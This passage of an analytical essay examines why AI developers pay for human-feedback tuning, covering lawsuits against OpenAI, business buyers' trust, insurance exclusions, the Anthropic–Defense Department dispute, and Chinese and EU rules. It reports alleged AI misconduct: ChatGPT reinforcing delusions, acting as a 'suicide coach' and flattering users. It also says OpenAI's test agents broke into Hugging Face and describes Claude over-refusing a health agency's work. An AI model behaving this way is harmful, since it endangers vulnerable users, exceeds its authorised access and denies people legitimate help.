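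The measurements all point in the same direction, but they come from the company that sells the product and rely on its own definition of a good response. The 65% fall for suicide and self-harm reflects other new safeguards as well as the retrained model, so we don't know how much of it came from tuning.

Multiplying the test scores in the last row by the number of users would be misleading, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to make a model fail. It warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The retrained model failed 9% of the hard test on suicide and self-harm, but this doesn't mean that ChatGPT mishandles 9% of the 1.2 million people in that category, or 108,000, each week. Retraining also reduced failures more on the hard test for psychosis and mania (by 89%, from 73% to 8%) than in live use (by 65%).

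### When the deployer pays

The clearest ruling on who pays for a chatbot's mistake held the deployer responsible. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to refund the difference. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

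The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on. It held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It made no difference that another page stated the policy correctly. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot was probably simpler than today's models, since the conversation took place the month ChatGPT was released. But the reasoning doesn't depend on how the chatbot worked, and it would apply equally to a bank that built its assistant on another company's model.

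If the chatbot had given the same answer to 10,000 bereaved travellers and each had won the same award, the airline would have owed about C$8 million. But few people go to a tribunal over a fare difference of C$650, so errors like this probably cost deployers more in refunds and staff time than in damages.

### The private suits against OpenAI

Developers face much larger claims. OpenAI was facing around 80 injury and state suits in the United States by mid-October 2026, as well as 29 over copyright, according to the unofficial count in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026).

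Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI on 26 August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and became his "suicide coach", as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported. Seven more suits followed in November, four over deaths and three on behalf of survivors. Six of the seven people were adults, according to a list published by the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, so protections for teenagers alone would not have covered them.

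In February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate twelve of the suits, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, reports in its *Case Update* that the court found common questions of law and fact, as one would expect when many people have used the same model. The order decides only where and how the cases will proceed. Lawyers filed four more suits in San Francisco on 14 October, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. As of 1 December, the families did not yet know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

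Federal courts have made some early rulings, but none on whether OpenAI is at fault. On 13 April 2026, a judge refused to dismiss a suit brought for the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. The decision was about procedure, since OpenAI had argued that the family was already suing in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

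Other federal suits concern the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which a ChatGPT user killed eight people in February 2026. The province, suing alongside victims and their families, alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, Law360 reported in *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. Better tuning would not answer that allegation, which concerns how people at the company handled a warning they already had. OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss in September, Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. It asked for dismissal again on 7 December, arguing that it has no duty to warn comparable to a psychotherapist's, Bot Mutiny reported in *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Days earlier, a judge had refused to keep the shooter's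 chat logs entirely sealed.

The family of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide, sued another developer, Character.AI, which offers conversations with invented characters. The judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. The family, Character.AI and its business partner Google agreed to settle in January 2026, according to AI Directory. They did not announce an amount, and the settlement doesn't show who would have won.

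### The states' suits

A state can claim on behalf of its whole population, so the sums are larger. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight suits use the same lawyers and share long identical passages. The states allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe while the chatbot was giving dangerous medical advice, reinforcing delusions and in some cases encouraging users to harm themselves. They want civil penalties, damages and changes to the product, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI responded that it already has protections for children and will keep improving them.

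Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) puts the fines at up to $50,000 per violation. If a court counted each affected user as a violation, the maximum penalty would grow in proportion to the N in the formula, reaching $5 billion for 100,000 users.

Oregon sued OpenAI on 17 November for at least $2.035 billion, or roughly $480 per resident. According to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026), the state accuses OpenAI of breaking Oregon's Unlawful Trade Practices Act by presenting ChatGPT as safe for children. The state also alleges that young users can easily bypass the protections in a new version for teenagers. Attorney General Dan Rayfield told OPB that no specific incident in Oregon led to the suit.

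California sued OpenAI on 16 November over its agents. In July, agents that the company was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the public's safety or rights. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. A spokesman told Boone that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major lab has identified.

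The complaint also alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while training and experimenting with its models. If so, tuning for release does little to prevent this kind of loss, because the damage happens before the product is finished. No court has yet decided whether any of the states' allegations are true.

### How tuning decisions become evidence

In a product-defect claim, plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT's design made it unreasonably dangerous. They usually don't need to prove carelessness, but they must persuade the court that a chatbot is a product. *Raine v. OpenAI*, a summary by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, describes that question as novel. Plaintiffs often try to show a defect by pointing to a safer design the company could have used, which for a language model may be the same model with different tuning. OpenAI's October 2025 results could help them because they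 suggest that a few months' work removed most of the substandard responses. American courts often exclude later repairs as evidence of fault to avoid discouraging companies from making them. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's Supreme Court held that the state's version of this rule doesn't apply to strict product-liability claims.

To prove negligence, plaintiffs must show that the company owed them a duty of care, breached it and caused the injury by doing so. Causation is hard to prove when someone was ill or suicidal before opening the app. What the company knew also matters, so a failed pre-release test, a guideline telling raters to reward warmth or a public statement could become evidence. In *Helping people when they need it most*, for example, OpenAI acknowledged cases where "content that should have been blocked wasn't".

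The states rely mainly on consumer-protection law, under which the issue is whether the company misled its customers. A state may not need to prove that any particular person was injured if it can show that the company knew its product was less safe than it claimed. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to increase engagement. The best-known example of this sycophancy is a 2025 update to GPT-4o.

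Tuning can also help a company defend itself in court. OpenAI told the court in the Tumbler Ridge cases that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. A jury might take those numbers as evidence that the company acted responsibly, or that it had many chances to notice her. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for the company after ChatGPT falsely accused a radio host of embezzlement. The judge gave weight to OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and its warnings that they could still occur.

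Companies therefore have reasons both for and against measuring their failures. OpenAI has published an estimate that implies 1.2 million people a week have conversations about suicide with ChatGPT, so it can hardly argue that it didn't foresee them. But a company that never measured its failures would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care, and it couldn't know whether its fixes worked.

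### Costs before any judgment

A company starts paying legal bills long before a court orders damages. OpenAI must answer overlapping claims in many state courts at once. It hasn't published its legal bills, but if each of the 80 or so cases cost $1 million to defend, the total would be about $80 million. Other developers have similar expenses. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported that Elon Musk's xAI must keep defending a proposed class action over sexual deepfakes made with its Grok model, after a judge declined to pause the case or move it to Texas.

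Courts can also intervene early. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within days, a judge ordered the company to keep his account locked until 6 May and to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

Changing the product also costs money. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) described a 120-day plan that OpenAI announced a week after the Raines sued. The company began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which use more computing per answer. It also said more than 90 physicians in 30 countries would advise on mental health and help evaluate its models. Parental controls and crisis referrals need support staff as well as engineers. Withdrawing a feature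 can cost more, because the company loses the revenue it earned. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters, which had been the app's main attraction.

### Acting before the verdicts

The loss-avoidance view is weakest on c, the cost of each harmful output. Courts have issued few final judgments that put a price on one. Moffatt's case cost Air Canada C$812, and Walters's cost OpenAI only its legal expenses. Edelson (2026), a law firm that represents many of the plaintiffs, lists a $1.5 billion recovery from an AI company, but that was a copyright settlement unrelated to user harm. A sceptical finance director could conclude from this record that harmful outputs cost little.

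Defenders of the view reply that companies act on expected liability, well before any verdict. A 5% chance of losing Oregon's claim in full has an expected cost of about $102 million, and a cautious company would pay more than that to remove the risk. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims by nearly every state over harm to children on its social networks (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Many of the states' claims against OpenAI resemble the ones that Meta settled.

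OpenAI's behaviour fits this reply but doesn't prove it. The company announced its plan a week after the Raine suit and deployed the retrained model a month later, although no court had ordered either. But according to the addendum, OpenAI was already working on better tests for emotional distress when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August, before the Raines sued. Fear of bad publicity or concern for users could have led to the same changes.

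A company's expected liability also has an upper limit, because it can't pay out more than it has. The most extreme losses therefore count for less in its budget than they would cost the people harmed. *Chat GPT Is Eating the World* argues that the claims against OpenAI are now large enough that any lawyer would consider what would happen in a bankruptcy.

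## The case that business customers pay for trust

A developer can also earn money from a model's good behaviour if business customers prefer models they can trust. Most of these customers are deployers, and a bad answer can harm them more than it harms someone chatting at home. People who use a bank's assistant see the bank's name and may not know which company trained the model. If the assistant misstates an overdraft fee, they blame the bank, and after *Moffatt v. Air Canada* the bank can't expect a tribunal to hold the chatbot responsible instead. On this view, deployers will choose the more predictable model or pay extra for it, and developers pay for human-feedback tuning to win those contracts.

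### What reliability saves a deployer

Much of the saving is in supervision. Suppose an insurer uses a model to draft 100,000 letters a month. An employee needs three minutes to check each one, which costs $2 at $40 an hour, and a wrong letter that goes out costs $100 on average in complaints and corrections. If the checker catches every mistake, checking is worthwhile when

error rate × cost of an error > cost of a check

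In this example, checking is worth paying for when the error rate is above 2%. If 5% of the letters are wrong, sending them unchecked would cost $5 a letter, so the insurer pays $200,000 a month for checking. If only 0.5% are wrong, that cost falls to 50 cents a letter, and the insurer saves $150,000 a month by letting the checkers go. An improvement from 5% to 3% would save far less, because someone would still have to read every letter.

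The insurer can save this money only if it knows the error rate. If it can't tell a model that is wrong 0.5% of the time from one that is wrong 5% of the time, and so checks the letters from both, the more accurate model is worth little more. Predictable errors also help. If most mistakes are in letters about disputed claims, the insurer can check those and send the rest unchecked.

### From questionnaire to contract

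Large companies often begin by sending the developer a questionnaire. They want to know where the developer stores their data, who can read that data, whether the developer will train on it, and how the developer tests for harmful outputs. Because the developer supplies the answers, a careful buyer also runs a trial.

A trial is good at revealing common errors. If a model handles n cases without a mistake, the buyer can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/n. The insurer would need about 150 correct letters in a row to be that confident of an error rate below 2%, and an employee could check them in a day. To be equally confident that fewer than one letter in 10,000 contains something seriously harmful, it would need 30,000 letters with no such content, which would take 1,500 hours to check. A developer therefore gains much more in trials from reducing everyday mistakes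 than from preventing rare disasters.

The US government's purchase of Claude is unusually well documented because a later dispute put the details into court records. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In June 2025, Claude received the highest federal cloud-security certification for unclassified information. A two-year agreement worth up to $200 million followed in July.

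A badly tuned model could pass those checks, since they mainly concern the company and the security of its systems. But the department and outside cloud providers also test each new version of Claude before anyone uses it operationally. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its behaviour with people's and with set baselines. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. Few ordinary deployers could afford to test every new version this way.

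Contracts shift some of the remaining risk to the developer, but usually not the risk of wrong answers, which tuning affects most. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have offered, on certain conditions, to defend business customers against copyright claims over their models' output. But standard service terms generally don't promise accurate answers, and they often cap the developer's liability at roughly what the customer has recently paid. A developer confident in its tuning could also offer to compensate customers for wrong answers. Such offers seem to be rare, which suggests that developers either don't trust their models that far or can sell them without making the offer.

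### Evidence that buyers act on trust

Developers themselves say that safety helps sell models. Ilya Sutskever said as early as 2022 that safer models were doing better in the market. Anthropic told the court in California that, apart from the argument over usage restrictions, it had "only ever received positive feedback" about Claude's performance from government customers. Anthropic was suing at the time, so, like Sutskever, it was not a neutral source. Satisfied customers may also have chosen a model for its ability or price, or because their cloud provider already offered it, which spared them from vetting a new supplier.

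Annual reports are a better guide to what companies fear, because American securities law requires public companies to disclose the main risks to their business. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* found that the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in filings made by mid-August 2025. Finance had one of the sharpest rises, from 14 companies to 63. A later count, in PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026), put the 2025 figure for the whole index at 83%.

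In the first count, 38% of companies named damage to reputation, the most common worry. But only 42 companies, or about 8% of the index, mentioned errors, inappropriate responses or breakdowns in AI that deals with consumers, the failures that tuning could help prevent. Slightly more (45) worried that their AI projects would disappoint. The figures cover every kind of AI, and lawyers write these passages partly to protect the company from shareholders who might later complain that they weren't warned. National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) calls such drafting "inherently defensive". A warning also costs a company almost nothing, so it can't show that the company would pay more for a better-behaved model.

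In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), individuals who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay a monthly fee for an AI service. Each one-unit rise in trust multiplied the odds by 1.52. If half of one group would pay, about 60% of a group one unit higher in trust would. But among those willing to pay something, trust had no significant link to the amount. The median offer was highest for help with work, at $8.99 a month, compared with $2 for mental health and emotional support.

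If business buyers behave similarly, trust could help a developer make the sale without allowing it to charge more. That would still justify a lot of spending on tuning. However, the result is a correlation, and people who expected AI to save them more were also more likely to pay. In the study's questions about one-off payments, the margin was similar to that for trust. People may also come to trust AI because they find it useful.

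Other experiments focused on privacy. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), users of a personalized AI service were willing to overpay, on average, for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. The researchers warn that most real labels send a weaker signal than a perfect guarantee. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) had people choose between hypothetical plans that differed in price, sponsored content, human review of conversations, and use of conversations for training. A developer could change all of these without retraining its model to behave better.

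To isolate the value of good tuning, a researcher would have to offer models of equal price and ability that differed only in how well they behaved, to buyers spending real money. *PRISM-X* (2026), a set of experiments on tuning models to individual users, includes a suitable auction. Participants bid the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four assistants. The researchers pick one assistant at random and sell the subscription at cost to anyone who bid at least that much. The bid affects whether someone buys but not the price, so nobody gains by bidding more or less than the subscription is worth to them. The same auction among companies' purchasing managers would be much better evidence than sales figures or annual reports.

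### When buyers can't see the tuning

Buyers who would pay for good tuning may have trouble recognizing it. Two models can sound equally fluent in a demonstration even if only one developer spent months correcting rare failures. Economists call this a "market for lemons", after George Akerlof's 1970 account of used-car buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones.

Suppose buyers would pay $10 per thousand answers from a carefully tuned model and $4 from a careless one. If half the models are of each kind and buyers can't tell them apart, they will pay about $7. A careful developer with costs of $8 loses money at that price, while a careless one with costs of $3 makes a profit. Once the careful developers give up, buyers expect only careless models and pay $4. They can no longer get carefully tuned answers, even though they would pay $10 for answers that cost $8 to provide.

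*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people choose in such a market. The researchers recruited 330 participants online for 30 decisions about skin lesions, loan applications and possibly fake hotel reviews. In each round, participants could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. The researchers varied the number of lemons from three to nine and changed the set of systems after every round, so participants couldn't stick with one that had worked.

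Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw a test-accuracy score, but a third of the lemons had high scores too. Six of the ten systems were lemons, so choosing at random gives the right answer 45% of the time (0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 15%), below the 55% the researchers expected from a person working alone. Choosing only among the high-scoring systems, four good ones and two lemons, raises the average to 65%. An imperfect label can therefore make a market worth using when people would otherwise do better to avoid it.

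Participants made better choices with the scores, enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, although the benefit shrank when nearly every system was bad. Without scores, they used AI too little when most systems were good and too much when most were bad. With full information, they avoided the bad systems and could easily identify the good ones, but they delegated only about 58% of decisions and earned about 20% less than they would have by delegating everything. A developer that proves its model reliable may still struggle to persuade customers to rely on it.

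The problem is less severe in business purchasing than in this experiment. A company can run a trial, stay with a supplier for years and compare experiences with other customers, and a well-known developer has a reputation to lose. But these advantages mostly help buyers judge ordinary reliability, because rare failures are as hard for a purchasing department to observe as for anyone else.

Developers already publish system cards describing how they tested a model and what they found. These cards are often detailed, and a false statement in one could become evidence in court. But developers choose most of what goes into them, and Erlei and colleagues point out that sellers have an incentive to publicize good results and obscure bad ones. Benchmarks make comparison easier because they give every model the same questions, but they can rank products in the wrong order, as OpenAI's hallucination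 research showed for tests that reward guessing.

An independent audit removes the seller's control over the results if the auditor can choose the tests and publish the failures. Erlei and colleagues cite evidence from other markets that such schemes can work. For example, when restaurants had to display hygiene grades, their practices improved and customers moved to restaurants with better grades. But kitchens change slowly, while a developer may replace its model several times a year, and an auditor would have to examine each replacement.

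### What insurers will cover

Insurers could, in principle, do some of this judging for buyers. If they could tell which models were likely to cause claims, they would charge less to insure companies that used the safer ones, which would reward good tuning. At present, many insurers are trying to avoid the risk altogether.

Many American insurers use standard policy wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in commercial general liability insurance, the basic policy that covers a business when it injures someone or damages their property. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), one form excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. A lawyer quoted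 in the article says insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the forms. The law firm Lathrop GPM reports that some insurers use broader "absolute" exclusions, which remove cover whenever AI is involved.

Under the standard forms, a deployer loses the same cover whether its model is carefully or carelessly tuned. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reprints the definition, which covers any trained system that can create content or responses. Insurers may have too little claims history to tell good models from bad ones. They also prefer independent risks, and a single flaw in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once.

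Other policies may still pay. The law firm Jones Day (2026) lists cyber insurance, cover for technology errors and directors' liability insurance as possibilities, depending on the loss. Another law firm, Fenwick, says insurers are replacing vague cover with explicit terms, which sometimes include AI but more often exclude it.

A deployer that must bear its own losses because of the exclusions has more reason to want a well-behaved model, but its insurer will not help it find one or give it a discount if it does. A cautious company may instead decide not to put a chatbot in front of its customers at all.

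### The customer that wanted fewer restrictions

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic shows that a customer can distrust a developer because of the limits it sets. In late 2025, the department asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. His argument is more credible than most developers' statements about safety because it put a large contract at risk.

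Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at a meeting on 24 February 2026, but said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Anthropic refused the department's terms two days later. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it.

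The two restrictions were terms of use rather than tuning. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Training shapes how the model behaves, separate safeguards monitor its use and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy lists what customers agree not to do. In the government's version, monitoring was limited and could not change the model's behaviour, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy or seeing the department's prompts. If the department had broken the restrictions, Anthropic's remedy would have been a contract claim.

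An earlier problem, closer to over-refusal, arose in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model suitable for the agency's work, and the court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the solution. Refusals that make sense for the public can make a product useless to disease experts, so deployers may want tuning specific to their work as well as better tuning in general.

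On 27 August, the court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for public criticism. The court noted that a deployed Claude model doesn't change, that Anthropic can't alter or shut it down, and that the department could test each new version for hidden biases.

A federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on 25 September under a broader procurement law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that two of the three judges upheld the department's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department can't use systems "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targeted subversion and deception, not a contractor that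 was open about its restrictions. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The two courts' descriptions of the technology are compatible. A usage policy can't make an installed model refuse an order, but a customer that expects to upgrade also depends on how the developer will train the next version. According to Lawfare, the government's stated worries included undisclosed guardrails in Anthropic's products. Testing can reduce that worry but can't remove it, because a hidden restriction might appear only in situations nobody thought to test. Testing has the same limit for deployers who worry that a model has had too little safety training.

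The dispute also shows how quickly trust in a supplier can affect its sales. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about associating with it, and a partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Claude was no less capable than before the announcement, so a change in the product can't explain the reaction. But these customers feared losing government business, so their reaction isn't evidence that they would have paid more for a better-tuned model.

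## The case that the law requires it

Governments can demand good behaviour from a model even when customers won't pay for it. On the compliance view, developers pay for human-feedback tuning because the law forbids certain outputs, and a company that allows them risks a fine or the loss of a market. This explains the spending better when laws restrict what a model may produce, because retraining can help a developer obey them. It explains less when laws require a company to publish safety plans, report incidents or label its products, which it can do without changing the model.

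Even where the law restricts outputs, a developer can usually run a filter instead of tuning the model. A filter is a separate program that checks users' requests or the model's answers and blocks the bad ones. Filters are often cheaper than retraining and quicker to change. The argument that the law requires tuning is therefore strongest where a filter wouldn't be enough, and the closest example is in China.

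### China's duties for providers and raters

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through an API. Companies that only research AI or use it internally are exempt. Providers must "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and keep out content such as incitement to subvert the state, ethnic hatred, obscenity and harmful falsehoods. They must also take steps to prevent discrimination and make answers more accurate.

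Article 8 regulates the work of raters. A provider that uses people to label data while developing a model must write clear rules for them, train them and spot-check their work. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the problem through measures such as "model optimization training", and report to the authorities. Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023) reported that the final version softened several duties from a draft published that April. The final version dropped the draft's three-month deadline for retraining.

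The penalties come mostly from China's existing laws on cybersecurity and data. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can issue warnings or order corrections, and they can suspend a service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. For a company with mostly Chinese users, being unable to operate would cost far more than most fines.

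### Test questions and pass rates

The details are in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Officially the standard is only recommended, but its drafters intended it to support the filing process, so a company that ignores it may have trouble getting a service approved.

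The standard lists 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, age discrimination, leaks of trade secrets and useless answers from a medical service. Its appendix describes how to test for them. The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and updates them every month. People then check the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn from this set, and software checks its answers to at least 1,000. In each test, at least 90% of the answers must be free of every listed risk.

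The 90% requirement applies to the model's output before any other processing, so a company can't pass by placing a filter between the model and the user. It has to change what the model writes, either by choosing the training text more carefully or by tuning the model. No major Western law sets a comparable pass mark for a model's unfiltered answers.

The mark is fairly lenient, however, because it combines all the risks. In a bank of 2,000 questions, four of the risks could have as few as 50 questions each. A model that failed all 200 of those questions would still score 90% if it got everything else right.

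The standard also limits over-refusal. A provider must make its model refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others. To test this, the appendix calls for two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer, and a sample of at least 300 from each. The model should refuse at least 95% of the sample from the first bank and no more than 5% of the sample from the second.

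The model has to answer questions on subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes. Blocking every question that mentions a sensitive word would help a company pass the first test but make it fail the second. The model needs to distinguish a request to explain how the National People's Congress works from a request for a leaflet calling for its abolition. Example answers and preference data are well suited to teaching such distinctions.

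The rules for raters are also stricter than those in the Interim Measures. Companies must test raters before they start work, retrain them periodically, and never let the same person label and review the same task. A second person must approve every label intended to make the model safer, while ordinary labels need only a sample check from each batch. Companies therefore pay for more human attention per safety label. They must also let users opt out of having their conversations used for training, which reduces the supply of free feedback. A companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Generative AI Data Annotation Security Specification* (2025), adds requirements for labelling platforms, rules, staff and checks.

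Safety fine-tuning is one of the standard's suggested ways to improve a model before release. When monitoring reveals a problem after release, the company is supposed to correct the model through methods such as targeted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

The standard's effect on what companies do is less certain. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated the State Administration for Market Regulation's text, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely companies in China compete and how quickly they release models. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among the organizations that helped draft the standard, and they may have agreed to thresholds their models could already meet. China is still the best evidence for the compliance view. But much of the training its law requires is for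 political conformity, so compliance there isn't always evidence of a safer product.

### Europe's duties for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, since 2 August 2025. It requires them to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, but tuning a model with human feedback does not fulfil any of these duties.

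The Act adds duties for models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general-purpose AI obligations*, the Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10^25 operations. Developers must test these models, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour. They must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. They must describe any "alignment and fine-tuning" in their documentation, but the Act doesn't set a standard for how well the tuning has to work.

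The duty to reduce risks can be a reason to tune. A code of practice offers ways to comply, and DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes how the code relates to the Act. Training a model to refuse certain requests is one of the code's suggestions, along with cleaning the training data, filtering inputs and outputs, and limiting who can use the model. A developer worried about biological weapons could do all of these and, under the code, could largely decide how much to spend on each.

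Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused, complaining of legal uncertainty and measures that go beyond the Act, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act, and the European Commission expects them to report how they will do so. Developers of general-purpose models can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

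A deployer that tunes someone else's model could become a provider under the Act and take on some of these duties. The European Commission's guidelines set a rough threshold for this, which is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute. InstructGPT's tuning used about 1.8%. A bank that adjusts a model to answer questions about its accounts will almost always stay below the threshold, so this part of the law gives it little reason either to tune or not to.

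### The ban on nudification

The EU has a more direct rule for sexual images. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

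The ban covers apps designed for this purpose, often called nudification apps, but can also cover a general chatbot that makes images. A company breaks the law by selling such a chatbot if banned material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the company lacks adequate safeguards. People and businesses that use the system are liable only if they mean to create the material. Euronews (2026) quoted the MEP Sergey Lagodinsky as saying "we are going against the technology itself", because lawmakers can't control how people behave.

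The regulation's preamble lists "refusal training" among the possible safeguards, along with cleaning the training data, filtering content and restricting use. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it, even when users make foreseeable attempts to get around them. In many chatbots, a language model turns the user's request into instructions for an image generator, and a language model tuned to refuse the request never sends those instructions. A hosted service could also scan each finished image, which may work better when a user has disguised the request.

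Filters are weaker protection for downloadable models because users can run the model without them. Refusal training is harder to remove because it is part of the model itself. A determined user can undo it by retraining the model, but the ban applies only to material that users can produce without "significant technical modification". The ban therefore gives developers of downloadable models a stronger reason to tune, although whether their safeguards are adequate also depends on how they distribute the model.

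Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, that is €700 million, which would pay for a lot of tuning. For small companies, the lower amount applies. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), so companies don't yet have final guidance on which safeguards are adequate.

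Companies can meet other duties about AI-generated content without tuning their models. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A notice on the screen is enough. Companies must also put machine-readable marks on generated content, which they can do with separate software. Jarovsky gives a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover for failing to add the marks.

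### The duties that Europe postponed

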